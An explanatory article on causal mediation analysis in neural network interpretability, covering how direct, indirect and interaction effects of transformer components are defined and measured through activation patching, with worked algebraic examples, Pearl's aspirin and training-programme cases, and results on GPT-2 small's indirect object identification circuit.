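# Interaction and the non-additivity of direct and indirect effects in neural networks

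## What are total, direct and indirect effects inside a neural network?

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a cause into an indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable (the mediator), and a direct effect, which reaches the outcome by other routes. Epidemiologists and social scientists use it to find out, for instance, how much of a treatment's benefit comes from a change in patients' behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, use the same definitions. Here the cause is a change in the input text, the outcome is a number that summarises the network's output, and the mediator is one of the network's components.

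Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but often not in a neural network, because a component's effect on the output can depend on activations in the rest of the network. Measuring the discrepancy requires exact definitions, and the literature has two sets of them with overlapping names.

### The drug and the aspirin

The standard example comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001). A drug causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or may strengthen or weaken the drug's action. So the drug can affect recovery both through its own chemistry and through the aspirin.

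The total effect compares recovery with and without the drug while patients take aspirin as they please. Pearl's direct effect is the change in recovery when patients get the drug but each takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. A manufacturer who wants to eliminate the drug's headache side effect needs to know the direct effect to tell whether the drug would still work. The indirect effect is the change when patients don't get the drug but each takes as much aspirin as they would have taken on it. Pearl calls both effects "natural" because each patient takes an amount of aspirin they would have chosen under one condition or the other. In a *controlled* direct effect, the experimenter fixes one dose of aspirin for everybody.

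Pearl then describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only when aspirin is present. With aspirin held at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. Suppose aspirin alone also does nothing for the disease, so that the natural indirect effect is zero too. The total effect is still not zero, because the patient recovers with the drug but not without it.

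### The components of a transformer

The networks here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. An *activation* is any number or vector that the network computes along the way. Training fixes the network's weights, but its activations change with the input.

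At each token position the network keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds its output to it. An *attention head* is a component that moves information between positions: it takes a weighted mixture of what the stream holds at the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the stream at the current one. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, computing a nonlinear function of the stream there and adding the result back. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write one layer as two lines:

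z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)

x_next = z + MLP(z)

Here x is the stream that enters the layer, each h is the output of one head, and z is the stream after attention. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

The bare x in the first line and the bare z in the second are the residual connections, which let information get around any single component. It can get around a head through x and the other heads in its layer, and around an MLP through z. These routes make up the component's *bypass*. In the aspirin example, the component corresponds to the aspirin and the bypass to the drug's own action.

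Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, made this substitution in a study of gender bias. Given the words "The nurse said that", a language model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and this rise is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron (a single number inside an activation), they left "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man".

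### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence on how such effects combine comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John". The task amounts to finding the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups by function.

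They scored the model by its *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Since a transformer turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, this difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The average across 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of prompts.

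Measuring an effect also requires a second prompt for comparison. This prompt usually keeps the sentence template but replaces all the names with three unrelated ones. For the prompt above, it might be "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the sentence has no single plausible answer. The score is still the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", although neither name appears in the new prompt.

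Wang and colleagues used three-name prompts of this kind in two ways. To trace which heads influence the output or one another, they paired each prompt with its own three-name counterpart and copied activations over from it. To knock out a head, they replaced its activation with an average over many three-name prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues pair each prompt with a single counterpart when they measure effects on the IOI task, because the definitions below require a value that the component takes on an actual second input, and no input produces the average activation.

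### Four runs and five effects

The original prompt is the *clean* input, a, and its altered partner is the *corrupted* input, a′. The corrupted input is the baseline, so every effect is measured for the change from a′ to a. M is the chosen component, and M(a) and M(a′) are its activations on the two inputs. Y is the output score, such as the logit difference. Everything that follows uses four runs of the network, listed here beside the four situations of Pearl's awkward patient, where 1 means recovery and 0 means no recovery.

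| Run | Input | Value of M | Pearl's patient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | clean | clean | drug, aspirin | 1 |
| Y(a′) | corrupted | corrupted | no drug, no aspirin | 0 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | clean | corrupted | drug, no aspirin | 0 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | corrupted | clean | no drug, aspirin | 0 |

The first two are ordinary runs. For the other two, a researcher stores M's activation from one run, starts the network on the other input, and overwrites M with the stored value when the computation reaches it. The components after M then work from the altered stream, so their activations may match neither ordinary run, but the bypass keeps its original value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the output as a function Φ(r, h), where r is what the bypass carries and h is what M adds. With primes for the corrupted values, the four runs in the table are Φ(r, h), Φ(r′, h′), Φ(r, h′) and Φ(r′, h),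 which cover every combination of the two values of r and h.

Five differences between these runs have names.

| Effect | Contrast | Pearl's patient |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a′) | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | 0 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 1 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 0 |
| Total direct effect | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) | 1 |

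Both indirect effects measure what happens when M changes from its corrupted value to its clean one. The bypass stays corrupted for the pure version and clean for the total version. Giving aspirin to the untreated patient does nothing, while taking it away from the treated patient eliminates the whole recovery, and both are fair measures of what the aspirin does. Similarly, both direct effects measure what happens when the input changes, with M held at its corrupted value for the pure version and at its clean value for the total version.

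*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) introduced the distinction between the total and pure versions of an effect. The two differ by the mediated interaction, which is the part of the change in output that appears only when M and its bypass change together.

Interpretability researchers call the two patched runs *noising* and *denoising*. Noising puts the corrupted activation into a clean run, which gives Y(a, M(a′)). The drop from Y(a) is the total indirect effect, which measures how much the output loses when one component fails in an otherwise clean run. Denoising puts the clean activation into a corrupted run, which gives Y(a′, M(a)). The rise from Y(a′) is the pure indirect effect, or how much of the output one component can restore by itself. Both are forms of activation patching, which some authors call causal tracing or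 interchange intervention. Noising is the more common choice for ranking components by importance, according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, so most published rankings use the total indirect effect.

### One name for two contrasts

Few of those rankings are labelled "total indirect effect". The usual term is "natural indirect effect", which different papers use for different contrasts. Pearl's natural indirect effect starts from the baseline condition, so it is the pure indirect effect. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, showed that what researchers often take as the indirect effect is the sum of a pure indirect effect and a mediated interaction. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, he kept "natural" for the sum of the two, and they follow him because noising yields that sum. Fu (2024), in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, applies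 the term to both contrasts and distinguishes them with an index t, which is 0 when the treatment is absent and 1 when it is present.

| Source | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | natural indirect effect | no separate name |
| VanderWeele | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
| Vig and colleagues | natural indirect effect, as a proportional change | no separate name |
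| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
| Fu | natural indirect effect, t = 0 | natural indirect effect, t = 1 |

From here on, "pure indirect effect" means the contrast in the middle column and "total indirect effect" means the one on the right, whatever a cited author calls them. Some statisticians combine these terms with "natural", as in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, which has a "pure natural" and a "total natural" version of each effect. The terms for direct effects are less confusing, since the "natural direct effect" in both Pearl's work and that of Vig and colleagues is the pure direct effect.

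Vig and colleagues use the original prompt, the one about the nurse, as their baseline, and the edited prompt as a. Their procedure inserts an activation from the edited prompt into a run on the original. Someone used to calling the original prompt "clean" would call this noising, while under Vig and colleagues' choice of baseline it measures a pure indirect effect. Both descriptions are correct. Swapping the roles of the two prompts turns the pure indirect effect into the total indirect effect with its sign reversed, so a reported figure is ambiguous unless the reader knows which prompt was the baseline. Vig and colleagues also divide by the baseline score, because the raw ratios vary widely from prompt to prompt, so their numbers are not on the same scale as differences in logits.

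### The same prompt, run four times

For a patient, we cannot observe most of the table of runs. A doctor who gives the drug sees Y(a) for that patient but not Y(a′). Mixed cases such as Y(a′, M(a)) are even harder to observe. The doctor would have to give an untreated patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken under treatment, and as Pearl points out, the only way to learn that amount is to treat the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each subject goes through both conditions in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Robins and Richardson (2010) argued more generally, in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, that without added assumptions the pure direct effect matches no comparison that a randomised experiment on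 the treatment, the mediator and the outcome could make.

Medical and social researchers therefore estimate these effects under assumptions about quantities that nobody can observe together. Fu describes Pearl's assumption that the mediator's value under one treatment is independent of the outcome under another. No experimental design can guarantee this, because nobody can both take and not take a treatment. If the estimated direct and indirect effects don't add up to the estimated total, the cause could be a real interaction, but it could also be a false assumption, an unmeasured common cause or a small sample.

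A network with fixed weights removes these doubts. As Vig and colleagues observe, an experimenter can produce the model's output for the same text under any intervention. Anyone with the weights can repeat each of the four runs and get the same answer, apart from rounding. If the sum of the pure direct and pure indirect effects for a pair of prompts differs from the total effect by half a logit, that gap is a property of the function the network computes, and more data would not shrink it. A patched run may put the network in a state that no ordinary text would produce, so one can still doubt whether it is a good guide to how the network normally works, but that doubt affects how to interpret the gap rather than its value.

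Sampling error returns when researchers average over prompts, as nearly all of them do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over 1000 IOI pairs, enough to estimate the means precisely, but for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

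## Why do the direct and indirect effects not add up to the total effect?

Two equations are enough to produce the discrepancy. Let the input be a single number x, with x = 0 as the corrupted input and x = 1 as the clean one. The mediator and the output are

M = 1 + x

Y = x + M + 2xM

When the input changes, M rises from 1 to 2. The input also affects Y without going through M, in the first and third terms, so x acts as the bypass. The four runs give the following results.

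| Run | x | M | Y = x + M + 2xM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |
| Y(a′) | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | 0 | 2 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 |

The total effect is 7 − 1 = 6. The pure direct effect is 4 − 1 = 3, and the pure indirect effect is 2 − 1 = 1. They add up to 4, which is 2 less than the total effect.

### What the product term does

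Without the term 2xM, the four runs would give 3, 1, 2 and 2. The direct effect of 1 and the indirect effect of 1 would then add up to the total effect of 2.

The product term makes the effect of M depend on x. When x is 0, the product is zero, so raising M from 1 to 2 adds only 1, through the plain M term. When x is 1, the same increase adds 1 through the plain M term and 2 through the product. That extra 2 appears only when x and M both have their clean values, and neither patched run has both.

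Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, gives the formulas for any model of this shape. Write the mediator as M = b₀ + b₁x and the output as Y = c₀ + c₁x + c₂M + c₃xM. As x goes from 0 to 1,

pure direct effect = c₁ + b₀c₃

pure indirect effect = b₁c₂

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + b₁c₃

The remainder, b₁c₃, is the change in M multiplied by the coefficient of the product term, which here is 1 × 2 = 2. The product term also contributes two of the three units of the pure direct effect, because M starts at 1 rather than 0. A finer decomposition, also due to VanderWeele, separates out those two units as the reference interaction.

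As Pearl points out, these formulas allow the total effect to be nonzero when the direct and indirect effects are both zero. For example, setting b₀, c₀, c₁ and c₂ to zero and the other two coefficients to 1 gives M = x and Y = xM. These equations describe the patient who takes aspirin only when taking the drug and recovers only with both.

Transformers multiply activations by one another in many places, most visibly in attention. Each attention head adds a sum of products to the stream. Each product is an *attention weight* between 0 and 1 times a *value* computed from the stream at one token. The weights also depend on the stream. The head compares a vector from the current token (the query) with a vector from each of the other tokens (the keys), and a closer match produces a larger weight.

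Suppose M writes into the stream at one token, and the bypass carries the information that determines where a later head attends. In the worked example, x would be the later head's attention weight on that token and M would be the value there. Doubling the value doesn't change the later head's output if the weight is 0, but adds the full increase to it if the weight is 1.

Interactions also arise where the formula contains no obvious product. A component and its bypass add their contributions into the same stream, so any later nonlinear function will mix the two. For example, squaring their sum gives (r + h)² = r² + h² + 2rh, where the last term multiplies the bypass r by the component's output h. The functions inside an MLP are also nonlinear, as is the softmax that turns matches between queries and keys into attention weights. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before a head or an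 MLP by dividing it by the spread of its entries, so a component that increases the spread shrinks the contribution of everything else in the stream.

### Splits that add up and a split that does not

The total effect does divide exactly into a direct and an indirect part, provided that both parts use the same patched run. With the noising run as the halfway point,

Y(a) − Y(a′) = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] + [Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)]

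6 = 3 + 3

The first bracket is the total indirect effect and the second is the pure direct effect. The denoising run works equally well as a halfway point:

Y(a) − Y(a′) = [Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a))] + [Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)]

6 = 5 + 1

This time the total effect is the sum of the total direct effect and the pure indirect effect. In both equations, the output of the patched run is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

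Adding the pure effect from each equation gives 3 + 1 = 4, which is 2 less than the total effect of 6, because both pure effects start from the corrupted run and neither includes the final step to the clean run. Adding the total direct and total indirect effects gives 5 + 3 = 8, which is 2 too many, because both end at the clean run.

To get from the first equation to a statement about pure effects, replace the total indirect effect with the pure indirect effect plus the difference between them. That difference is

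[Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] − [Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)] = 3 − 1 = 2

Removing the brackets gives Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′), which is the mediated interaction. The result is the three-way decomposition that VanderWeele published in 2013:

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + mediated interaction

6 = 3 + 1 + 2

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the same identity for an attention head or an MLP in a transformer. They assume nothing about Φ, the function that maps the bypass and the component's output to the score, so the identity holds for any network and any output score.

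As the brackets show, the mediated interaction is a difference of differences. It compares the effect of M's change on the output when the bypass is clean with its effect when the bypass is corrupted. Grouping the four terms the other way gives the total direct effect minus the pure direct effect, 5 − 3, which is also 2. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* interprets the interaction in this second way, as the change in the exposure's effect when the mediator moves from its baseline value to its new one. Both interpretations are correct, so a researcher can't tell from the number whether M controls the bypass or the bypass controls M. An interaction of 2 could arise whether the bypass sets an attention weight and M supplies the value, or the reverse.

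### The effect of the reverse change

Pearl's 2001 paper has no separate interaction term. It divides the total effect into two parts with a minus sign between them:

total effect (a′ to a) = natural direct effect (a′ to a) − natural indirect effect (a to a′)

The last term belongs to the opposite change of input. Its baseline is the clean run, and it measures what happens when M moves from its clean value to its corrupted one while everything else stays clean. In the example this is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a) = 4 − 7 = −3. The natural direct effect is 3, and 3 − (−3) = 6. The proof takes one line, because Y(a, M(a′)) appears in both terms and cancels:

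[Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)] − [Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a)] = Y(a) − Y(a′)

The identity also holds with the two kinds of effect swapped, so the total effect equals the natural indirect effect of the forward change minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. The first is 1 and the second is 2 − 7 = −5, so the total effect is again 1 − (−5) = 6.

Pearl conceded that these relationships look strange, and he showed that they reduce to an ordinary sum in a linear model. In that case, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect but not its size, so subtracting the reverse effect is the same as adding the forward one. In the worked example, the sizes differ. Raising M from 1 to 2 when x is 0 raises the output by 1, while lowering M from 2 to 1 when x is 1 lowers the output by 3.

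Denoising measures the gain of 1, which is Pearl's natural indirect effect for the forward change. Noising measures the change of −3, which is his natural indirect effect for the reverse change. Researchers report that drop as a positive 3 and call it the component's indirect effect. In a linear network, the two methods give the same figure.

Social scientists faced the same choice between two ways of calculating an indirect effect before anyone patched a neural network. In linear models, they either multiplied the treatment's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome, or subtracted the direct effect from the total effect. The two methods agree when the model is linear. But in the worked example, the first gives 1 × 1 = 1, if x stays at its baseline of 0 while M varies, and the second gives 6 − 3 = 3. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*,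 reports that attempts to extend either method to nonlinear systems produced "distorted and irreconcilable results".

In the same article he objects to defining the indirect effect as the total minus the direct effect. This definition guarantees that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but he considers the resulting quantity redundant. It also describes a change in the opposite direction from the total and direct effects, which makes it hard to compare mediated and unmediated paths under the same conditions.

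Both complaints apply to noising. A single noising run, combined with the two ordinary runs, gives both the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect. These two sum to the total effect whatever the network computes, so checking the sum only checks the subtraction. To find out whether a component interacts with its bypass, a researcher also needs the denoising run. The complaint about direction is weaker when the researcher wants to know what a working model would lose if one component failed, because that failure is itself a change away from the clean run.

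### How far the mediated path suffices, and how far it is necessary

When M interacts with the path that bypasses it, there are two answers to how much of the effect goes through M. Pearl expresses both as fractions of the total effect. The first is the natural indirect effect divided by the total effect, which is the share that the mediated path is sufficient to produce by itself. The second is 1 minus the ratio of the natural direct effect to the total effect, which is the share for which the mediated path is necessary.

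sufficient: 1/6

necessary: 1 − 3/6 = 1/2

In his 2014 article he calls the first share "explained by" mediation and the second "owed to" it. One-sixth of the change in Y would still occur if the input could act only through M, and half of the change would disappear if M could no longer respond to the input. Since the total minus the pure direct effect is the total indirect effect, the fractions are the denoising and noising results, each divided by the total effect of 6. The gap between them, 1/3, is the mediated interaction as a share of the total.

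The direct path is sufficient for 3/6 of the change and necessary for 5/6. The two paths' sufficient shares add up to 2/3 and their necessary shares to 4/3. Because neither sum is 1, neither pair of shares divides the total effect between the paths.

Pearl illustrates the fractions with a training programme for students. Some students do more than three hours of homework a week and some don't, and his invented data give these pass rates:

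| | More than three hours | Three hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| In the programme | 80% | 40% |
| Not in the programme | 30% | 20% |

The programme also raises the share of students who do that much homework from 40% to 75%. Overall, it raises the pass rate from 24% to 70%, a total effect of 46 percentage points.

Getting students to do more homework without the programme would produce only a small part of its benefit, even if it were cheaper. If students outside the programme were given the extra homework, an additional 35% of them would do enough of it. Homework adds 10 points to the pass rate outside the programme, so the gain would be 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 points, a little over 7% of the total effect of 46 points. The natural direct effect is 32 points, so a school that ran the programme but somehow prevented the increase in homework would lose the other 14 points, or about 30% of the benefit.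 Homework alone accounts for 3.5 of those 14 points. The other 10.5 are the mediated interaction, which exists because homework raises the pass rate by 40 points inside the programme and by only 10 outside it.

The intended use determines which fraction matters. Pearl recommends the total effect minus the direct effect for a policy that tries to prevent an outcome by weakening the mediated path, because this difference is the most that any such policy could achieve. An engineer who plans to remove a behaviour from a network by disabling one component is in the same position, so the noising result is the relevant one. The denoising result is relevant to an engineer who wants to induce the behaviour on a new prompt by inserting the component's activation.

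### When the parts exceed the whole

The mediated interaction can also be negative. Keep M = 1 + x and let the output be

Y = 4x + 3M − 2xM

The clean run gives 6 and the corrupted run 3. The noising run gives 5 and the denoising run 6. The total effect is therefore 3, the pure direct effect is 2 and the pure indirect effect is 3. The two pure effects sum to 5, and adding the mediated interaction of −2 gives the total effect of 3.

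Here, restoring M in the corrupted run returns the output to its clean value, so the mediated path is sufficient for the entire change (3/3). Corrupting M in the clean run lowers the output by only 1, so the path is necessary for only a third of the change (1 − 2/3). The drop is small because the bypass now supplies most of what M would have added. A researcher could therefore conclude that M accounts for all of the change or for little of it, depending on whether they had only the denoising run or only the noising run.

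Head 9 of layer 9 (L9H9) in GPT-2 small shows this pattern at a larger scale. Wang and colleagues classed it as a name mover, a head that copies the right name to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured its mean pure indirect effect on the IOI task as 2.575, the highest of any head in the model. Its mean mediated interaction was −2.281, so its total indirect effect was only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294, which ranked twelfth. These figures are averages over prompt pairs, and the identity still holds after averaging because it contains only sums and differences. These averages alone don't show which other components make up for the head's absence.

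### Which effect is "pure"?

Denoising and noising can disagree by a factor of almost nine, so it matters whether one is a better measure of what a component does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that denoising isolates the component's own effect, while noising mixes it with something else.

Their argument relies on the *path-specific effect*, the effect that a cause transmits along a chosen set of routes when every other connection keeps its baseline value. If the chosen routes are those through M, the bypass carries its baseline value r′ while M contributes its clean value h, so the output is Φ(r′, h). Subtracting the baseline output Φ(r′, h′) gives the pure indirect effect, which denoising measures. Noising measures the sum of that effect and the mediated interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that noising inflates or deflates the component's effect by the full size of the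 interaction, and that researchers who rank components by noising have mistaken this sum for the path-specific effect. On their account, the 3 that noising gives in the worked example is M's own effect of 1 plus an interaction of 2.

The algebra is correct, but the word "blocked" is misleading. Blocking the bypass here means fixing it at its corrupted value, r′, which the later layers still take as input. The pure indirect effect, Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′), therefore measures the effect of changing M with the bypass held at r′, while the total indirect effect measures it with the bypass held at r. An effect of M alone would be the same in both cases, which happens only when the mediated interaction is zero.

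Suppose a researcher switches the baseline to the clean input and measures effects for the change from a to a′. The four runs and their outputs stay the same, but "direct effect" and "indirect effect" now refer to differences between different pairs of outputs.

| Effect | Change from a′ to a | Change from a to a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 6 | −6 |
| Pure direct effect | 3 | −5 |
| Pure indirect effect | 1 | −3 |
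| Mediated interaction | 2 | 2 |
| Total indirect effect | 3 | −1 |

Both middle columns satisfy the three-way decomposition, since −5 − 3 + 2 = −6. In the right-hand column, the pure indirect effect comes from noising, which puts the corrupted activation into the clean run. The other patched run, which gives the pure indirect effect in the left-hand column, now gives the pure effect plus the interaction, which is −3 + 2 = −1. The interaction keeps the same size and sign because swapping a and a′ in its formula only reorders the four terms.

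The exchange also affects how to interpret the interaction's sign. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, a positive interaction indicates that the rest of the model amplifies the component's effect. That is true in the left-hand column, where the interaction raises the effect from 1 to 3. In the right-hand column, the same interaction of +2 shrinks the effect from −3 to −1. With either baseline, M's change changes the output by 2 more when the bypass is clean than when it is corrupted.

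An example that Vaidyanathan and colleagues take from epidemiology supports the same conclusion. In a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, alcohol appeared to raise the risk in younger people and lower it in older ones. Alcohol has two effects, and a full account gives both along with the ages, rather than treating the effect in the young as pure and the effect in the old as a contaminated version of it.

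"Pure" has a clearer meaning in medicine because the baseline is often the absence of something. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* looks at whether smoking leads to strokes by widening the venules, or small veins, in the eye. Pure mediation here means that wider venules affect the risk of stroke even in non-smokers, and mediated interaction means that they affect it only in smokers. A corrupted prompt is another complete input rather than an absence, and the bypass carries a full set of activations from it. When the corruption only swaps the two names in an IOI sentence, either prompt could serve as the baseline.

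The three-name prompt is arguably a more neutral starting point, since it has no repeated name and so removes the task itself. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues document a drawback. Nine heads in the IOI circuit detect the repeated name or help to detect it, so they have nothing to detect in a prompt without one. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26 heads, while denoising ranks only one of them there. Their pure indirect effects are close to zero because the baseline prompt has no repeated name, even though the circuit depends on them when it performs the task.

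Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't recommend replacing one ranking with the other. They agree with Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that the interaction can carry important clinical information and that statisticians too often treat it as a nuisance. They also claim that the pure indirect effect is the part that flows through the component alone. This claim is still disputed, and it holds only relative to the baseline the researcher chose. If a study reports both patched runs and names the baseline prompt, readers can calculate either version of the indirect effect.

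## What do the four parts of VanderWeele's decomposition measure?

In the worked example, M = 1 + x and Y = x + M + 2xM, and two of the three units of the pure direct effect come from the product term. The three-way split counts these two units as direct because M didn't change, which hides that they require M to be nonzero.

VanderWeele's 2014 four-way decomposition separates them. The researcher must also choose a fixed *reference value* for the mediator, written m*. In medicine the reference is often zero, as when researchers ask what a drug would do if nobody took aspirin.

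### Two more runs

The reference value m* adds two runs to the original four. Y(a, m*) and Y(a′, m*) are the outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs with M set to m*. In the worked example, with m* = 0, these outputs are 1 and 0.

| Part | Formula | Requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(a, m*) − Y(a′, m*) | neither mediation nor interaction | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Reference interaction | [Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)] − [Y(a, m*) − Y(a′, m*)] | interaction only | 3 − 1 = 2 |
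| Mediated interaction | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) | both | 7 − 2 − 4 + 1 = 2 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | mediation only | 2 − 1 = 1 |

"Mediation" here means that the input changes M, and "interaction" means that the input's effect on the output depends on the value of M.

To prove that the parts sum to the total effect, add them one at a time. The controlled direct effect and the reference interaction contain the same two runs at m* with opposite signs, so those runs cancel:

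controlled direct effect + reference interaction = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)

This is the pure direct effect. Adding the pure indirect effect gives

Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′, M(a)) − 2Y(a′)

Adding the mediated interaction cancels both patched runs and one copy of Y(a′), which leaves Y(a) − Y(a′). Numerically, the running total goes from 1 to 3, then 4, then 6. The proof does not depend on how the network computes Y.

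*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* shows that the reference interaction, like the mediated one, is a change in the input's effect as M changes. In the example, the input change raises Y by 1 when M is held at 0 (the reference value), by 3 when M is held at 1 (its corrupted value) and by 5 when M is held at 2 (its clean value). The reference interaction is the increase in this effect from 1 to 3, and the mediated interaction is the increase from 3 to 5.

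### Changing the reference value

The researcher could have chosen a different m*. These are the four parts for three choices:

| m* | Controlled direct effect | Reference interaction | Mediated interaction | Pure indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 (corrupted value) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (clean value) | 5 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

Only the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction depend on m*, and they always sum to the pure direct effect of 3. When m* is M's corrupted value, the controlled direct effect equals the pure direct effect and the reference interaction is zero. When m* is M's clean value, the controlled direct effect equals the total direct effect, and the reference interaction is the mediated interaction with its sign reversed.

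This is harder to see in versions of the formulas where m* also appears in the mediated interaction. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2020) starts from such a version. That version sums over every value m that the mediator could take, and each term measures an interaction between m and m*. The term for the clean value is added, the term for the corrupted value is subtracted, and every other term has weight zero. The pieces containing m* are the same in every term, so they cancel.

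For the linear model with a product term, M = b₀ + b₁x and Y = c₀ + c₁x + c₂M + c₃xM, the four parts are

controlled direct effect = c₁ + c₃m*

reference interaction = c₃(b₀ − m*)

mediated interaction = c₃b₁

pure indirect effect = c₂b₁

The reference interaction is c₃ times the distance from m* to M's starting value, and the mediated interaction is c₃ times the distance M then moves. A mediator that starts far from m* and barely responds to the input will have a large reference interaction and a small mediated one.

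### A mediator that is on or off

The formulas are simplest when M can only be 0 or 1 and the reference value is 0. Let

I = Y(a, 1) − Y(a, 0) − Y(a′, 1) + Y(a′, 0)

This is the extra effect of the input when M is on. Then

controlled direct effect = Y(a, 0) − Y(a′, 0)

reference interaction = I × M(a′)

mediated interaction = I × [M(a) − M(a′)]

pure indirect effect = [Y(a′, 1) − Y(a′, 0)] × [M(a) − M(a′)]

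Suppose the change of input never switches M off. If M is off on both inputs, the total effect equals the controlled direct effect. If M is on for both, the total effect is the controlled direct effect plus the reference interaction. If the change switches M on, the reference interaction is zero, but the mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect can add to the controlled direct effect. A single case therefore has at most one of the two interactions, although an average over many cases can include both.

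Pearl's training programme provides an example of such an average. Let M be 1 for a student who does more than three hours of homework a week. Among students who do less, the programme raises the pass rate from 20% to 40%, so the controlled direct effect is 20 points. Among those who do more, it raises the rate from 30% to 80%, which is 30 points more. Without the programme 40% of students already do that much homework, and with it 75% do. In percentage points, the four parts are

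controlled direct effect = 20

reference interaction = 30 × 0.40 = 12

mediated interaction = 30 × 0.35 = 10.5

pure indirect effect = 10 × 0.35 = 3.5

The four parts sum to the total effect of 46. The 12 points of reference interaction exist because many students already do enough homework to benefit more from the programme. A school would keep those 12 points if it prevented the programme from increasing homework, but would lose them if it banned long homework altogether.

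### Regrouping the parts

The effects in earlier decompositions are sums of these four parts. *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of VanderWeele's book on the subject, lists five such sums:

| Sum | Parts | Worked example, m* = 0 | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect | controlled direct + reference interaction | 3 | 32 |
| Total direct effect | controlled direct + both interactions | 5 | 42.5 |
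| Total indirect effect | mediated interaction + pure indirect | 3 | 14 |
| Portion eliminated | both interactions + pure indirect | 5 | 26 |
| Portion attributable to interaction | both interactions | 4 | 22.5 |

Each two-way or three-way split groups the same parts differently. In the worked example, the total effect of 6 splits in these ways:

- pure direct + total indirect = 3 + 3
- total direct + pure indirect = 5 + 1
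- controlled direct + portion eliminated = 1 + 5
- pure direct + mediated interaction + pure indirect = 3 + 2 + 1
- controlled direct + portion attributable to interaction + pure indirect = 1 + 4 + 1

The portion eliminated is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. It measures how much of the input's effect disappears when M is held fixed at m*. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, this subtraction yields the indirect effect if there is no interaction or confounding, but with an interaction the result no longer has a meaningful causal interpretation. The four-way decomposition does give it an interpretation, as the sum of the total indirect effect and the reference interaction. Because it includes the reference interaction, the difference is still not an indirect effect when there is an interaction.

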